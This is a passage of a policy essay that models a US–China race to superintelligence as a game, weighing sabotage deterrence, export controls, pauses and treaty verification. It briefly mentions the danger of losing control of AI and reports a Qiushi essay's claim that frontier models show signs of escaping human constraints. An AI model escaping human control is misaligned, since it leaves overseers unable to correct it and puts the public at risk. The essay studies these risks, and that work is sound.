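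The second danger is losing control of the AI, because an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. A lead is most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, but such fast improvement also leaves the least time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled the AI could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

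These dangers lower a state's payoff from racing while the other holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one ninth, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

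Another of their examples requires much more trust. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because a 10% chance of ruin is better than a 20% chance. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Both examples are stag hunts, but a modest inspection system might provide enough assurance in the first and not in the second.

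The weakest assumption is that a state's leaders see all three dangers as losses. Concentration of power is a loss for citizens but could benefit the person who ends up in charge. A leader who wants that power and trusts his own engineers would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The prize for winning

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Safety work slows capability growth, so a state that does more of it loses security if its rival keeps racing. The paper treats the result as a prisoner's dilemma.

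Suppose a state's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, and its capability is 10 if it races and 6 if it holds back. Racing then adds 4 to its security whatever its rival does. If ψ is 1.5, each state gets −5 when both race and −3 when both hold back, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 5 when both race and 3 when both hold back, which is a deadlock.

Under this argument, the payoff from racing alone is higher and the payoff from holding back alone is lower. Its weakest assumption is that leaders will ignore disaster because domination by a rival is a more immediate threat. The formula has no term for disaster. If racing by either state also caused both states an expected loss of more than 4, each would hold back as long as the other did, and the game would be a stag hunt for either value of ψ.

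*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accounts for the risk of disaster and still predicts a race. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect a net loss, because coming second would be worse. On this account, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But a state that expects a loss even from coming first would be better off if nobody raced. Suppose coming first is worth −1, coming second −3 and no race 0, and each state has an even chance of winning if both race. The states are then in a stag hunt, and each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

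People can fail to consider joint restraint as an option. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain built a railway, if Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build.

Other recent models do allow for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up during a race could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

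### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using threats, rather than trust, to discourage racing. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project by degrading its training runs, launching open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

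The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone. Suppose two states face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and a lone pauser gets 0. If the lone pauser has an even chance of wrecking its rival's project, which would leave the racer with 1 and the saboteur with 3, then racing alone yields 3 on average and pausing alone yields 1.5. The game becomes a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one third, meaning that a state does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above one third.

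The proposal's weakest assumption is that states can sabotage one another without starting a war. If every attempt carried a one-in-ten chance of a war that lowered each side's payoff by 20, the saboteur's average payoff would fall from 1.5 to −0.5. The saboteur would do better to let its rival win, and a rival that knew this would not believe the threat of sabotage. A crisis could also begin over Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

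Sabotage also has to remain possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side needs to see enough of the other's projects and be able to disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

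Deterrence also makes protection look aggressive. Jervis described this in nuclear strategy, where a country that could shield its cities from retaliation would be freer to attack. A highly protected data centre would have the same effect if peace depended on the threat of sabotage. Yet AI companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft, and Hendrycks and colleagues want them to do so, to keep the models away from terrorists. They suggest steps to keep deterrence stable, including clear warnings about how each side would escalate, more openness about data centres, and sites far from cities.

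### Talks and export controls in late 2026

The two governments had begun to cooperate on AI accidents by the autumn of 2026. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed steps the White House had taken around a September state visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the reports could bring their estimates of the danger closer together. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and each government can decide what to report.

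Some Chinese official writing had also become more alarmed. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on LessWrong, called it the strongest language on this risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party publishes *Qiushi* largely for its own officials, so the essay is probably better evidence of the party's beliefs than a speech to foreigners. But like the remarks at Davos, it is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

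Meanwhile, both governments were restricting exports. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, which became available again on 1 July. On 16 October China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public.

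Chip controls make a slowdown less risky for the United States, because China would find it harder to catch up. They also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China if it would preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the nuclear test ban. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to permanent second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

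Jervis thought coercion of this kind often fails in the short run and, in the long run, convinces the other side that the state is aggressive. He suggested making the rival less vulnerable instead. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because the Soviets would then have less to fear from restraint. By that reasoning, the United States might offer China something that would reduce the harm to China if the United States cheated, such as access to safety research or a guaranteed share of AI's benefits.

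### From banned uses to a speed limit

Coordination with authoritarian governments is the last step of the plan Amodei published in September. As ABC News reported, he listed several possible agreements, from most to least feasible. The first column of the table gives his proposals, and the other two cover what each would involve.

| Agreement | What a country would give up | What a rival could not easily check |
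|---|---|---|
| A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Little, unless it has a secret weapons programme | Secret government work |
| Tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body | Some time and some secrecy | Models that a company uses only in-house |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Part of its rate of progress | How a company uses AI in its own research |

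The easier agreements would do less to slow the race. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so a ban on helping terrorists get them would require little trust, but it would leave both governments free to develop AI at full speed.

Amodei argued that a speed limit would still be worthwhile, because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". This claim is easiest to defend if both countries slow down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and China needs a year to reach the present American level. If only the United States slows down, China catches up in a year if the American speed falls by half, or in five years if it falls by a tenth. These figures assume steady speeds. When AI does much of the research, the faster country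 also gets better AI researchers, so a small difference in speed could quickly grow.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. But a country that can already retaliate gains little from more missiles, whereas nobody knows of a level of AI beyond which further progress stops mattering. A speed limit would preserve deterrence only until someone's AI became strong enough to overcome it.

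In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power. Parrack thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research because, as AI improves, a country can use its computing power to run more AI researchers and workers. Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail: China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would matter a good deal because, if five American companies had equal shares of the American total, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's computing power.

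A nine-to-one advantage may reassure Americans and worry China. Jervis noted that a state whose security comes from being stronger than others can use that strength to exploit them. Both countries are safest when neither would suffer greatly if the other cheated, but both would suffer if cooperation collapsed.

### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would instead stop before bargaining. Lifland wants an early American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks the American lead is far too short for the country to make superintelligence safe by slowing down on its own. If talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

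A visible American pause would let China choose after seeing what the United States had done. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, China would then pause too if it were in a stag hunt, because it would get 4 for pausing and 3 for racing. If China raced anyway, the United States could restart. A failed pause that took up a tenth of the race would leave the United States with 1.8, slightly less than the 2 it would get if both raced from the start, while a pause that China joined would bring it 4. Pausing would be worthwhile if the chance of China joining was above 9%. That threshold rises to 33% if a failed pause takes up half the race, and to 50% if it means losing the race for good. The case for pausing therefore depends heavily on how soon the United States would know that China had not stopped, and how quickly it could restart.

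Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

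Others expect China to race whatever the United States does. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and does not seek coexistence. Leavy (2026) calls Anthropic's AI slowdown plan "a gift to China." If China would race to superintelligence regardless, American restraint would only expose the United States to exploitation.

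But a government can want to lead in chips, factories and ordinary AI and still prefer that nobody build a system it might not be able to control. Katzke and Futerman make this distinction about the United States, where most politicians wanted a general technological lead but had not chosen to race to superintelligence. China's industrial ambitions are therefore weak evidence that it would reject a deal, though the *Qiushi* essay is also weak evidence that it would keep one.

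### What inspectors could check

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. Khrushchev feared this about nuclear inspections, and a Chinese government with much less computing power than the United States might fear it about inspections of data centres.

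Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be smaller for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres. Satellites could observe these without revealing much that a rival didn't already know. States could also keep military AI in separate buildings, so inspectors would learn less about it.

| What a rival would want to know | How it could find out | What could defeat the check |
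|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellites, electricity use, supply chains | Training spread across many smaller sites |
| Where advanced chips are | Shipping records, inspections, location features in the chips | Smuggling and secret domestic production |
| What the chips are doing | Auditors, whistleblowers, controls built into the chips | Tampering and misleading records |
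| Whether researchers have found a more efficient method | Whistleblowers and spies | An idea leaves nothing for inspectors to count |

More efficient methods would gradually weaken the other checks. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous project halved every year, one that took 100,000 chips today would take about 6,000 in four years and be much easier to hide.

Chips might provide some of the assurance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests they could support guarantees that one country's AI work will not undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Each government would first have to trust the chips, and China might suspect that American-designed ones contained a backdoor. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that call traditional arms control ill-suited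 to AGI and propose new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

A complete halt to the largest training projects would be easier to verify than a speed limit, because inspectors would only have to recognise a forbidden project. A speed limit would restrict each country less but require more intrusive inspections. Both countries would keep working at the frontier, and inspectors would have to judge how much AI was speeding up research inside permitted data centres. METR found this hard to judge at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation.

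Even perfect inspections would not show what a government will want in five years, but Jervis thought inspections could still give warning. He recommended dividing a large agreement into small ones, so that each side could see whether the other had complied and would lose little if it hadn't. The United States and China could start by reporting accidents, then declare their largest data centres, and only later limit how those centres are used. But each step takes time to negotiate and test, so governments that expect superintelligence within a year or two may not complete many of them.
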